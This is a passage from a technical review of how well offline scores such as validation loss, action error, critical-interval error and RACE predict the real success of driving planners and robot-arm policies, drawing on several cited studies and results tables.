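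The eight-system comparison is also limited as a guide to choosing among checkpoints, because it ranks whole designs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of a single system in *iPad*, a paper named after that system. They scored 20 checkpoints from late in training with a NAVSIM-style formula on Bench2Drive's recordings, and drove them in the simulator. The total and progress scores correlated positively with driving quality, as in the eight-system comparison, but the collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively, so picking the checkpoint with the best collision score would have tended to select one that drove worse.

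Guo and colleagues suspect that the replayed traffic explains this result. A plan to merge in front of another car counts as a collision if that car continues as recorded, although a real driver would slow down. Their benchmark reserves only 50 short clips for such scoring, so the collision scores may also be noisy. Still, the result is a reason not to use a component of a score just because it sounds like a measure of safety.

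It also complicates the idea that comparisons within one design are safe. Wang and colleagues cite a technical report from Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which held-out loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as models of one family were trained with more data and computation. The relation did not hold across families. Those models probably differed far more in quality than 20 late checkpoints from the same design do. A score that tracks large improvements well can still be useless or misleading for choosing among such similar checkpoints.

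### Starting the car off course

Each four-second NAVSIM test starts where the human driver was, so the score doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from its own drift. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation, even though it simulates the car. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage, now NAVSIM's version 2. They reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render in advance what the cameras would have seen from about a dozen other positions, up to two metres to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it.

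The policy first plans from the real images, which yields a score *s*₁ and an end point *x̂*. It then plans again from each rendered view *i*, which starts at *x*_*i* and yields a score *s*₂,*i*. Views close to where the first plan ended count most:

*s* = *s*₁ · Σ *w*_*i* *s*₂,*i* / Σ *w*_*i*, with *w*_*i* = exp(−‖*x*_*i* − *x̂*‖² / 2σ²).

Cao and colleagues set σ² to 0.1. With distances in metres, a view half a metre from the end point gets 29% of the weight of a view at the end point, and a view a metre away gets less than 1%. Each candidate therefore faces roughly the situations its own plan would have led to, without being run in a closed loop.

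On 83 planners, the two-stage score had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop simulation, against 0.83 for a single stage. It needed 13 calls to the planner per scene where the full simulation needed 80, and with only about three rendered views per scene the correlation stayed above 0.85. The gain over one stage is modest, but the second stage exposes weaknesses that the first conceals. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, eight leading learned planners had lane-keeping scores of 94 to 96% from the recorded positions and 45 to 60% from the rendered ones. (Some drop is inevitable for a car that starts off centre.)

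Cao and colleagues checked whether poor rendering could explain such drops. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real views, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, and 44.2 on rendered views from off-course positions. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the off-course positions, so the test measured the effect of covariate shift without letting the car drive.

The method takes one to two hours of computation to reconstruct each scene, and its simulated traffic follows simple rules. The 83 planners in the correlation study received true positions instead of images, so the 0.89 correlation is not evidence about the rendering. That correlation is with results from another simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim one with real vehicles. The only physical vehicles in any of these driving comparisons are the two small robots that Aich and colleagues used.

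## Robot arms: validation loss against 930 real trials

A small robot arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anybody, so researchers can compare held-out scores with real performance, which they have hardly done for cars. But the early warnings about these scores came from simulation, where every checkpoint is easy to test. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on human demonstrations and tested checkpoints at regular intervals, with 50 rollouts each. On a task that required fitting a square nut over a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On a task that required two arms to pass a hammer between them, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%.

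The selection regret of 63 to 78 points is too large to be explained by noise, though noise does slightly inflate the highest of about 40 measured success rates. The validation loss reached its minimum within the first 15% of training, while success kept rising long afterwards, often as the loss rose too. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% did not help.

A community experiment that Hugging Face published in 2024, *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?*, found the same pattern in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, a diffusion policy's validation loss more than doubled while its success rate rose from 40% to 63%. In another task, a different type of policy's success rate rose from 53% to 62% while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

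### Four policy families on one arm

Cowling made the comparison on a real arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones. Two of the four policy families, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from scratch. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are *vision-language-action models*, which take a written instruction as well as camera images. Their developers had already trained them on data from other robots.

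The families also have different training objectives. ACT predicts the next 100 joint commands directly, and its validation loss is the average absolute error of those commands. The other three produce commands by removing noise, so their losses are not action errors. To put all four on one scale, Cowling ran each policy on the held-out recordings exactly as it would run on the robot, and measured its *action error*:

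action error = (1/*NHJ*) Σ ∣*â* − *a*∣.

Here *a* is the demonstrator's command and *â* is the policy's. The sum covers *N* recorded frames, the *H* steps the robot would execute before the policy receives a new observation, and the arm's *J* = 6 joints. For most final checkpoints, *N* was 13,372.

Within every family, checkpoints with a lower action error tended to succeed more often. The table gives rank correlations with success rate, which should be strongly negative for a useful score. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations trimmed to remove the pause before the operator's first movement.

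| Family | Checkpoints | Error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | Among policies with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
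| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

More demonstrations both lower the action error and raise the success rate, so any measure that improves with data will correlate with success. To find out how much of the −0.88 correlation this explains, Cowling simulated the live tests 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones, even though the action error carried no information about simulated success beyond the number of demonstrations. An evaluator could therefore have predicted success about as well by counting the demonstrations.

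The error may follow the number of training demonstrations so closely because a larger training set has ball positions closer to those in the held-out recordings. The median distance from the green ball in a held-out recording to the nearest green ball in training was 19 mm with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200.

The last column of the table compares policies trained on the same demonstrations, and none of its correlations is distinguishable from chance. This is limited evidence against action error, because the differences in live results between these policies were mostly noise. The live tests come from a companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026). When Cowling ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten ball placements, the number of successes differed by two on average, and most policies trained on the same data performed about equally well. SmolVLA is an exception.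 With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds succeeded 1, 3, 4 and 7 times out of ten, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

The effect of data quantity may also explain some of the more encouraging results. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands, then adapted each model to a real robot. As the hours increased, average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71, closely tracking the fall in the models' action error on held-out video. But there were only five amounts of data, and the error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours, so the number of hours alone would have ranked the models just as well. The result is useful for deciding whether to collect more video, but not for choosing among policies trained on the same video.

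Comparing data sets by the validation loss of their final checkpoints can also exaggerate the benefit of more data if every run has the same length. *λ₀* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that the loss reaches its minimum later when there is more data, so runs with less data spend longer training past their minimum.

### Lowest error, worst policy

Across families, policies with higher action error generally succeeded more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, while an error measure that ranked the policies perfectly would give −1. The table shows how the policies performed.

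| Family, 200 demonstrations | Steps scored per prediction | Successes | Arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 35 of 40 (88%) | 0% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 29 of 40 (73%) | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 24 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 15 of 40 (38%) | 48% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 24 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 90% |

Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error in the study, but it succeeds one time in ten, while ACT succeeds almost nine times in ten. Choosing by action error would therefore have given a selection regret of 78 points. The correlation is based on only five entries. Five of the 120 ways to order five items give a correlation of +0.90 or more, so a score unrelated to success would reach that level by chance about 4% of the time.

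A more serious caveat is that Cowling scored the families over different lengths of time. The robot executes 24 of Diffusion Policy's commands (0.8 seconds) before the policy receives a new observation, but 100 of ACT's (3.3 seconds). Predicting further ahead is harder, so ACT's error would be higher even if the two policies were equally good. Scoring every family over the same 24 steps would remove this difference, but Cowling leaves that to future work.

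SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both are scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and a success rate of 38%, while π0.5 had an error of 5.11 and a success rate of 73%. Cowling reads this as the same inversion on a small scale. With errors only 3% apart, it is closer to a tie, but the errors still didn't reflect the 35-point difference in success.

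### The arm that never starts

Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its rest pose. This failure, the most common in the study, ended 96% of the rollouts with untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% of those with SmolVLA, but never happened with ACT or π0.5. The motors were working, but the arm stayed still because the policy's commands stayed close to the starting position.

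The demonstrations appear to cause this failure, which resembles the inertia problem in driving. In a typical recording, the operator does not move for the first 2.8 seconds, and the camera images do not show when the movement will begin. The policy therefore learns to stay in the rest pose when it sees it. Since the image hardly changes while the arm is still, the arm can stay there until the 30 seconds run out.

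Held-out scoring cannot detect this failure to start, and even rewards it. The opening pauses make up about 17% of all frames, and holding still is correct in most of them. The policy is wrong only around the moment the operator starts to move. After that, the recorded arm is already moving toward the ball, and the policy may be very good at continuing from there. No demonstration shows an arm that has failed to start, because the operator always started.

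It is less clear why only some families froze. Cowling points to how far ahead they predict. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of motion, so at the start of most demonstrations they are trained only to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the start of the movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so prediction length cannot be the whole explanation.

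Removing the pauses from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70) across four matched combinations of seed and number of demonstrations. Action error did not reflect this improvement. It was slightly higher for the policies trained without the pauses, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because each was measured on held-out recordings with different frames.

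Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days, so some of the improvement could have come from a change in the set-up. That is unlikely, because a newly trained untrimmed policy, tested alongside the trimmed ones, still failed to start in nine of ten rollouts. Chance in training may matter more. Two other untrimmed policies started in 2 of 20 rollouts originally and in 12 of 20 after retraining with a running average of their weights. Action errors within such pairs differed by at most 1.5%.

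Lighting also affected the results, because the live tests took place in a dimmer room than the demonstrations. With brighter light, the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Held-out demonstrations have the same lighting as the training set, so they cannot show how a policy responds to a darker room.

Action error looked much more useful once the arm had started. For SmolVLA, action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among started rollouts, but −0.18 with how often the arm started. Cowling concludes that held-out error measures skill at the task but not the ability to begin it. That is plausible, but the −0.81 again pools policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and SmolVLA's success among started rollouts rose from 11% to 71% over that range. The number of demonstrations may explain much of this correlation too. An evaluator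 without live tests also cannot know which rollouts would start.

Cowling proposes an offline check for this failure. The evaluator would show each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and test whether its commands would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the results with how often the arm really starts, and the check would still miss failures caused by dim light if the frames were recorded in bright light.

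### Why the loss rises while the actions improve

In policy families that generate actions from noise, validation loss can rise while action error stays level or falls. In Cowling's study, validation loss for both Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, whatever the number of demonstrations, and two to five times as high by the end of training. Over the same period, action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations, and with 200 it fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

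Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, write the training objective of a diffusion policy as follows. Training takes a demonstrated action *a*₀ and adds random noise ε to it at a randomly chosen level *t*:

*a*_*t* = α_*t* *a*₀ + σ_*t* ε.

The network takes the observation and the noisy action *a*_*t* as input and predicts the noise ε. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all noise levels.

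Suppose the network's prediction amounts to saying that the clean action was *â*₀. Solving the equation for the noise gives (*a*_*t* − α_*t* *â*₀)/σ_*t*, so the squared error is

(α_*t*/σ_*t*)² (*a*₀ − *â*₀)².

The second factor is the ordinary squared error of the action, and the first grows without limit as the noise level σ_*t* approaches zero. If commands range from −1 to 1 and *â*₀ is off by 0.02, the error adds about 0.001 to the loss at σ_*t* = 0.5 and about 1 at σ_*t* = 0.02. A loss of 1 is what predicting zero noise would add on average. Flow matching, the method behind SmolVLA and π0.5, similarly magnifies small action errors at low noise.

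Longer training makes such errors more common on held-out data, because the network increasingly reproduces memorised actions. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that these policies work much like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and returning the actions recorded with it. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, the policy produced a sequence of actions from its training data. On a held-out frame, the demonstrator's action is close but not identical to some training action. A network that moves the noisy action firmly towards the training action has a large loss at low noise levels, but its final command to the robot differs only slightly from the demonstrator's.

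Measurements by Sun and colleagues fit this explanation. Later checkpoints had lower training loss at every noise level but higher held-out loss at low noise, especially for observations with few similar training examples. When they trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the policies' predictions for the same held-out frames first grew more alike, then less alike as each policy came to fit its own data.

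The rising loss is a valid warning in one respect, though. Sun and colleagues also ran policies many times from the same starting position and counted how often at least one attempt succeeded. This measure could fall late in training while the average success rate rose, because the policies became more reliable from starting positions they could already handle but lost their occasional successes from harder ones. Someone who plans to train the policy further may therefore prefer an earlier checkpoint, while someone who will deploy it unchanged usually wants the higher average.

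In Cowling's study, stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of its planned length. The action error at that point was up to 41% higher than at the end of the run. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm, so the drop in success rate from stopping early is unknown. ACT avoids this problem because its loss is itself an action error, and the two curves agree.

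### Moving a chess king

Action error can also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones, although it does not have the noise problem. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares with the same type of low-cost arm. They made most of their comparisons in a simulator, where 1,000 attempts per policy gave success rates accurate to about 3 points. Noise was therefore a much smaller problem than in Cowling's live tests, where it obscured many of the comparisons.

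With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates. No policy with fewer than about 4,000 updates ever succeeded, so choosing the policy with the lowest validation loss would have given a success rate of zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had reached 10%.

The action error fell steadily during training, as expected, but it hardly varied with the amount of data. After about 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 mm for every training set from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while the corresponding policies' success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. This is probably because most of the error was harmless. The simulated demonstrator varied its speed and path at random, so even an excellent policy would often be in a different position from the demonstrator at a given moment. But a grasp only a few millimetres off the king's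 axis knocks it over, and an average error of more than 20 mm can easily hide a difference that small.

The comparison is not quite exact, because Kripner and Straka measured the errors before the last stage of training and the success rates after it. In this stage, called the *cool-down*, the learning rate (the size of each training update) shrinks to zero over the final 10% of the run. With 10,000 demonstrations, the cool-down raised one checkpoint's success rate from 29% to 60%, while the same amount of extra training at a constant rate raised it to 49%.

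A checkpoint saved mid-run can therefore be a poor guide to what that run could produce. Live tests do not solve this, because if an evaluator tests one policy before its cool-down and another after it, the results may reflect the training schedule more than the data or the design. Kripner and Straka found that averaging the weights over the last part of training worked nearly as well as a cool-down, giving 57%.

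### Sixty-seven measures for a robot hand

Since neither validation loss nor action error is dependable, researchers have looked for other quantities to compute from recordings. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 67 measures against about 1,700 real trials of 281 policies from seven families. The task was to unplug a network cable and insert it into another socket with a five-fingered hand. The measures included validation loss, several kinds of action error, the smoothness of the predicted motion, and statistics from inside the policies' neural networks.

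Even if none of the 67 measures were related to success, about three would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck in any one comparison. Abbas and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests and required that the correlation keep its sign when they left out any single policy.

Only five of the 67 measures passed, and only for one group of 21 policies from the same family, all trained to insert the cable. These were the speed, length, directness, jerkiness and high-frequency content of the predicted path, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.80. Shorter and smoother paths went with more insertions, because policies with jittery predictions tended to hover at the socket and miss it. The five measures were so similar that they amount to a single smoothness score. None of the 67 predicted how often a policy would pick up the cable. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail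 at first contact, which a replayed recording cannot reproduce.

For the same 21 policies, validation loss correlated with success at +0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was calculated from the lowest loss in each training run, but the robot ran the final checkpoint, so it does not test whether a checkpoint's loss predicts its success.

The smoothness score is promising for shortlisting policies within one family, but Abbas and colleagues did not try it on a new set of policies after finding it. Used alone, it would also favor a policy that predicted no movement at all, because that policy would have the shortest and smoothest path possible.

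### What held-out error is good for

Cowling still recommends using action error to find broken runs and to check whether a policy is still learning. The error of a broken run, such as one trained on the wrong recordings, can stand out from that of similar runs. ACT's error stopped falling after 20 to 40% of its training, while Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving at the end. Loss on the *training* demonstrations cannot replace action error. A network fits 12 demonstrations more closely than 200, so the policies with the least data had the lowest training loss, even though they also had the lowest success rates.

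A flat action error is an imperfect signal even for deciding when to stop training. In Hugging Face's simulated tests, ACT's success rate rose from 53% to 63% between two checkpoints whose squared action errors differed by less than 1%. Cowling advises against using held-out scores to choose between seeds, finished checkpoints or policy families, or even to decide which policies to test on the robot.

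The studies of the ball-picking arm, the chess king and the robot hand each cover a single task, and Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once. The exact correlations will not carry over to other robots. Cowling's ranking across families depended heavily on a pause of a few seconds before one operator began to move. If the operator had started recording with the arm already moving, untrimmed Diffusion Policy might not have come last.

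## Improved scores on held-out demonstrations

Held-out error penalises every difference from the expert in the same way. An arm that carries a bottle higher than the demonstrator did can score worse than one that closes its gripper just short of the bottle, although only the missed grasp ruins the attempt. Three newer scores try to separate harmful differences from harmless ones, still using expert recordings without rewards.

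### Scoring only the decisive moments

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures error only in *critical intervals*, the short stretches of a demonstration where a small inaccuracy can decide the outcome, such as grasping or inserting an object. The paper found that errors elsewhere are typically five to ten times as large. There are many good ways to carry a bottle across a table, and carrying takes up much of the recording, so the average error over the whole recording mostly reflects the carrying.

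To find the intervals, Huang and colleagues originally watched some failed rollouts to learn where the task goes wrong. They then gave the demonstration videos and a few labelled examples to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. Watching failed rollouts is impossible for an evaluator who has none. The current version of the method instead gives an AI agent a general definition of an interval. An interval begins when the gripper is about 5 cm from an object it is about to touch, or 10 cm from a place where it must position something precisely, and ends when the contact or placement is complete. The agent leaves out transit, waiting and retreat, and if the demonstrator needed several tries, it counts only the last one.

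The score also imitates the way the robot uses its predictions. Because these policies use action chunking, the robot accumulates several predictions for the same moment and executes their average. The score therefore averages the last eight predictions too. It then allows for small differences in timing through *dynamic time warping*, which may match a predicted action to the expert's action one step earlier or later:

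error at one step = min over *P* of (1/∣*P*∣) Σ ‖*â*_*p* − *a*_*q*‖².

Here *â*_*p* is the averaged prediction for step *p*, and *a*_*q* is the expert's action at step *q*. *P* is a list of matched pairs (*p*, *q*) that runs forward in time, with *p* and *q* at most one step apart. A gripper that closes one step late adds little error under this formula. The *critical-interval error* is the median over all steps inside the intervals.

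### Twenty-seven simulated policies

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 vision-language-action policies in a simulator, with 20 attempts at each of 12 tasks. Success had a rank correlation of −0.87 with critical-interval error and −0.61 with raw error, which is the squared error over whole recordings.

The policies fall into six families, each varying one aspect of the model or its training. One policy belongs to two families. The correlations and regrets below come from the success rates and errors that Huang and colleagues list for each policy.

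| What varied | Policies | Correlation, raw error | Correlation, critical-interval error | Regret, raw error | Regret, critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 points | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 points | 0 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 points | 0 |
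| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 points | 0 |
| Vision-language backbone | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.9 points | 0 |

Raw error ranks policies worst when they were trained on different amounts of data. It rises with more data, although Cowling found that action error fell reliably as demonstrations were added to the ball-picking arm's training set. Of all 27 policies, a model trained on a fifth of the data has the lowest raw error, and it succeeds 10.8% of the time. Choosing by critical-interval error instead gives π0.5, which succeeds 53.3% of the time, so regret is 42.5 points lower.

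The column of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks. In three of the six families, the selected policy's error was less than 0.2% below the runner-up's, and each success rate is accurate only to within about 5 points. Much of the overall correlation also comes from the weakest policies, which are easy to recognise. Among the 14 policies that succeeded at least 17.5% of the time, critical-interval error has a correlation of −0.54, compared with +0.22 for raw error, so critical-interval error is still clearly better where the choice is hardest.

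Huang and colleagues then made both the test conditions and the held-out recordings differ from the training data. When objects started outside their usual area, the correlation was −0.88, compared with −0.77 for raw error. On five tasks absent from training, it was −0.69, compared with −0.36. The advantage disappeared with new backgrounds and table textures (−0.66, compared with −0.68). Many policies almost never succeeded with unfamiliar tasks or visuals, so there was little difference in success to rank them by.

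The results on a real arm were more mixed. For each of four tasks, Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies trained on different numbers of object and environment combinations. They tested the policies once with new objects and once in new environments, and ranked them each time by Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons. By the scores they list, the policy with the lowest critical-interval error ranked first in four of the eight rankings. The policy with the lowest raw error ranked first in two, which is what random picks would achieve on average.

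The failures were mostly in towel folding and unplugging a charger, where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. The average correlation in those tasks was −0.40, compared with −0.85 for pouring water and placing a mouse on its pad. For unplugging in new environments, the worst of the four policies had the lowest error on both measures. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy that performs well can still get a high error because it doesn't share the habits of the person who recorded the held-out demonstrations.

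### Distance from nearby expert actions

The *off-manifold norm* measures how far an action departs from what experts do in similar situations, regardless of what the expert did at that exact moment. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) devised it in *Much Ado About Noising*, a study of why policies that generate actions from noise sometimes beat policies that predict them directly. Validation error did not explain the difference. In a simulated task that requires very precise positioning, one noise-based policy succeeded 6% of the time when it generated actions in one step and 72% of the time when it used three, but its validation error barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.092.

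To calculate the norm for a predicted action *a*, the evaluator finds the *k* most similar states in the training data and places the expert's actions from those states side by side as the columns of a matrix *A*. The norm is the distance from *a* to the closest weighted combination of those actions:

off-manifold norm = min over *c* of ‖*a* − *Ac*‖.

Suppose an arm is sliding a peg along a slot, and in similar states the experts moved it 1, 2 or 3 cm along the slot and never sideways. A policy that moves the peg 4 cm along the slot has a norm of zero. A policy that moves it 2 cm along the slot and 0.5 cm sideways, into the wall, has a norm of 0.5. If the expert moved 2 cm at that moment, the policy that hits the wall would have the lower ordinary error.

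Because the weights *c* can take any value, moving the peg 2 cm *backwards* also has a norm of zero, and so does keeping it still. A policy that always output zero would get a perfect score on every task. If the nearby actions point in enough different directions, their combinations include every possible action, and the norm is zero for all of them.

Pan and colleagues measured the norm in states slightly off the expert's path, which they reached by adding noise to the expert's actions in a simulator. The best training methods had the lowest norms, although validation error was similar for all the methods. They compared five methods on one task, and they present the link between the norm and good control as a conjecture. The case for using the norm to choose checkpoints comes from Kim and colleagues, who calculated it on recorded observations and compared it with their own score, RACE.

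### RACE: multiplying scores along a recording

RACE also uses nearby expert actions, but it uses them to decide how large a deviation to tolerate. It needs successful reference recordings, which can be held-out demonstrations or rollouts of an earlier policy. Each candidate policy predicts a short sequence of actions at every recorded observation.

1. Split the action into groups with the same units, such as the gripper's position and its rotation. For each group *g*, measure the distance between the predicted and recorded actions at each step of the sequence, and average the largest half of these distances. The result is the deviation δ_*g*.
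2. Find the *k* most similar reference observations and measure the distances between the action sequences recorded there. The threshold η_*g* is a chosen quantile *q* of these distances, so it is wide where successful runs vary and narrow where they agree.
3. Score the group as *w*_*g* = exp(−max(δ_*g*/η_*g* − 1, 0)). Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, and larger ones score progressively less.
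4. Combine the *G* groups into a score for the step, *p* = −log((1/*G*) Σ exp(−*w*_*g*)), which gives the lowest group score extra influence.
5. Multiply the step scores along the recording, so that *C*_*t* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*t*. Average *C*_*t* over the recording, then over all recordings.

For example, successful runs might differ by 4 cm while the arm crosses open space but by only 0.5 cm just before it grasps a cup. A 3 cm deviation in open space then scores 1, and a 1 cm deviation at the cup scores exp(−1), or 0.37.

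Multiplication matters because later predictions count for less after a serious mistake. Once a policy has dropped a cup, correctly predicting where to put it no longer helps. For example, suppose two policies are scored over four steps. Policy A is perfect except for one serious mistake, and policy B is mediocre throughout.

| Policy | Step scores | Plain mean | Running products | Mean of running products |
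|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.775 | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32 | 0.51 |

A scores higher on the plain mean, but B scores higher on RACE. RACE's ranking depends on when A makes its mistake. If A makes it at the last step instead of the second, its running products are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and its score is 0.775 again. RACE then ranks A higher, even if the last step was the one that mattered. This is a weakness in practice because many manipulation tasks end with their most delicate step, such as an insertion or a placement.

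The formula in step 4 also penalizes errors less than it appears to. In some of the experiments, each of an arm's seven joints was a separate group. If one joint is wildly wrong and the others are perfect, the step still scores 0.78. The running product makes up for this if the error lasts, falling to 0.29 after five such steps in a row.

### Tests in simulation and on real arms

Kim and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten seeds per task and 12 checkpoints per run, and tested every checkpoint in 200 rollouts. They computed all the scores from ten successful recordings. In the table, signs are set so that +1 is a perfect ranking, and regret is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints.

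| Score | Correlation, expert demonstrations | Correlation, successful rollouts | Correlation, rollouts with added noise | Best checkpoint in top three (demonstrations) | Regret (demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 75% | 8% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 54% | 15% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 | 59% | 24% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 8% | 50% |

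RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs, compared with 8% for a random pick. It placed the best checkpoint in the top five in 95% of runs, so it is much better suited to shortlisting than to making a final choice.

With expert demonstrations, validation loss had a mean correlation of 0.91 on six of the eight tasks, slightly higher than RACE's 0.87. Its average over all eight is low because it nearly reversed the ranking on a can-sorting task (−0.89) and also misranked checkpoints on a coffee-making task (−0.40). RACE's main advantage here is that it never failed so badly, since an evaluator without rollouts cannot know whether validation loss will fail on their task. The advantage is larger when the references are rollouts, but those results are less certain because RACE's entries for two different tasks on successful rollouts are identical to three decimal places, which is probably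 a copying error.

In an ablation on four of the tasks, the full RACE score had a correlation of 0.76. Replacing the running products with a plain mean lowered the correlation to 0.63, and using the same thresholds in every state lowered it to 0.42. Varying the thresholds by state therefore contributes more than the multiplication does.

To check whether RACE can detect mistakes that ordinary error misses, Kim and colleagues added noise to a trained policy in two ways. Small noise throughout a box-closing task lowered its success rate by 4 points, while larger noise, added only as the robot aligned the lid, lowered it by 40 points. They matched the two so that each raised squared action error by about 2.5%, and the off-manifold norm also differed little between them. RACE fell by 1.4% with the small noise and by 53% with the larger noise. This is strong evidence that RACE can respond to the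 timing of an error, but the test covers only one policy on one task, and the mistake was deliberately placed where successful runs agree closely.

The real-robot experiments tested diffusion policies and π0.5 on three tasks each, with ten checkpoints per task and 30 rollouts per checkpoint, for a total of 1,800 rollouts. For the diffusion policies, validation loss and squared action error tended to rank checkpoints in reverse order of success. The off-manifold norm separated early checkpoints from later ones but barely distinguished among the later ones. RACE's rankings broadly agreed with success rates on all three tasks. For π0.5, every score correlated positively with success, and RACE did best.

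RACE made sizeable ranking errors even when its correlation was good. On a task of putting an apple in a bowl, the correlation was 0.83, but the MMRV, the average across policies of each one's largest misranked performance gap, was 23 points. RACE also used 30 held-out demonstrations per task, more than the 20 task demonstrations used for training. Someone with only 50 demonstrations might do better training on most of them and accepting a rougher choice of checkpoint.

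### Tuning a score without rollouts

All three scores have settings that someone must choose. The natural way is to pick the values that best predict success, but that requires rollouts, and an evaluator who has rollouts of the candidates can simply compare their success rates instead.

Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters for RACE in simulation:

| Settings | Rank correlation | Regret |
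|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately for each task | 0.80 | 9% |
| Shared, except for the number of neighbours *k* | 0.75 | 11% |
| Shared across all tasks | 0.69 | 13.5% |

The main simulation results for RACE average a correlation of 0.80 over the three kinds of reference recording, which matches the top row, so they appear to rely on task-specific settings. Kim and colleagues state that the real-robot results do. They do not give the values of these settings or explain how they chose them, in either the main text or the appendix, so it is unclear whether they used rollout outcomes to do so. If they did, an evaluator without rollouts could not expect a correlation of 0.80.

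The fairer figure for such an evaluator is 0.69, still well above the averages for the off-manifold norm (0.48) and validation loss (about zero) over the same three kinds of recording. But 0.69 may be too high, because Kim and colleagues may have chosen the shared settings using these eight tasks.

Tuning can inflate results most when there are few candidates. With ten checkpoints, the rank correlation of a worthless score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. Trying 20 unrelated worthless scores and keeping the best would give a correlation of about 0.6 on average. Different settings of the same score produce similar rankings, so the inflation would be smaller for RACE. Still, the real-robot tasks had only ten checkpoints each, so their high correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how many settings Kim and colleagues tried.

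The same question arises for the weights in the uncertainty-weighted error for driving models, but it is less serious for critical-interval error. Averaging eight predictions and allowing one step of time warping gave the best correlation on the same 27 policies that Huang and colleagues used for their main result. Without the averaging, the correlation was −0.80 instead of −0.87, still much stronger than for raw error. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length also made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring the right parts of the task, which an evaluator can identify without knowing which policies succeed.

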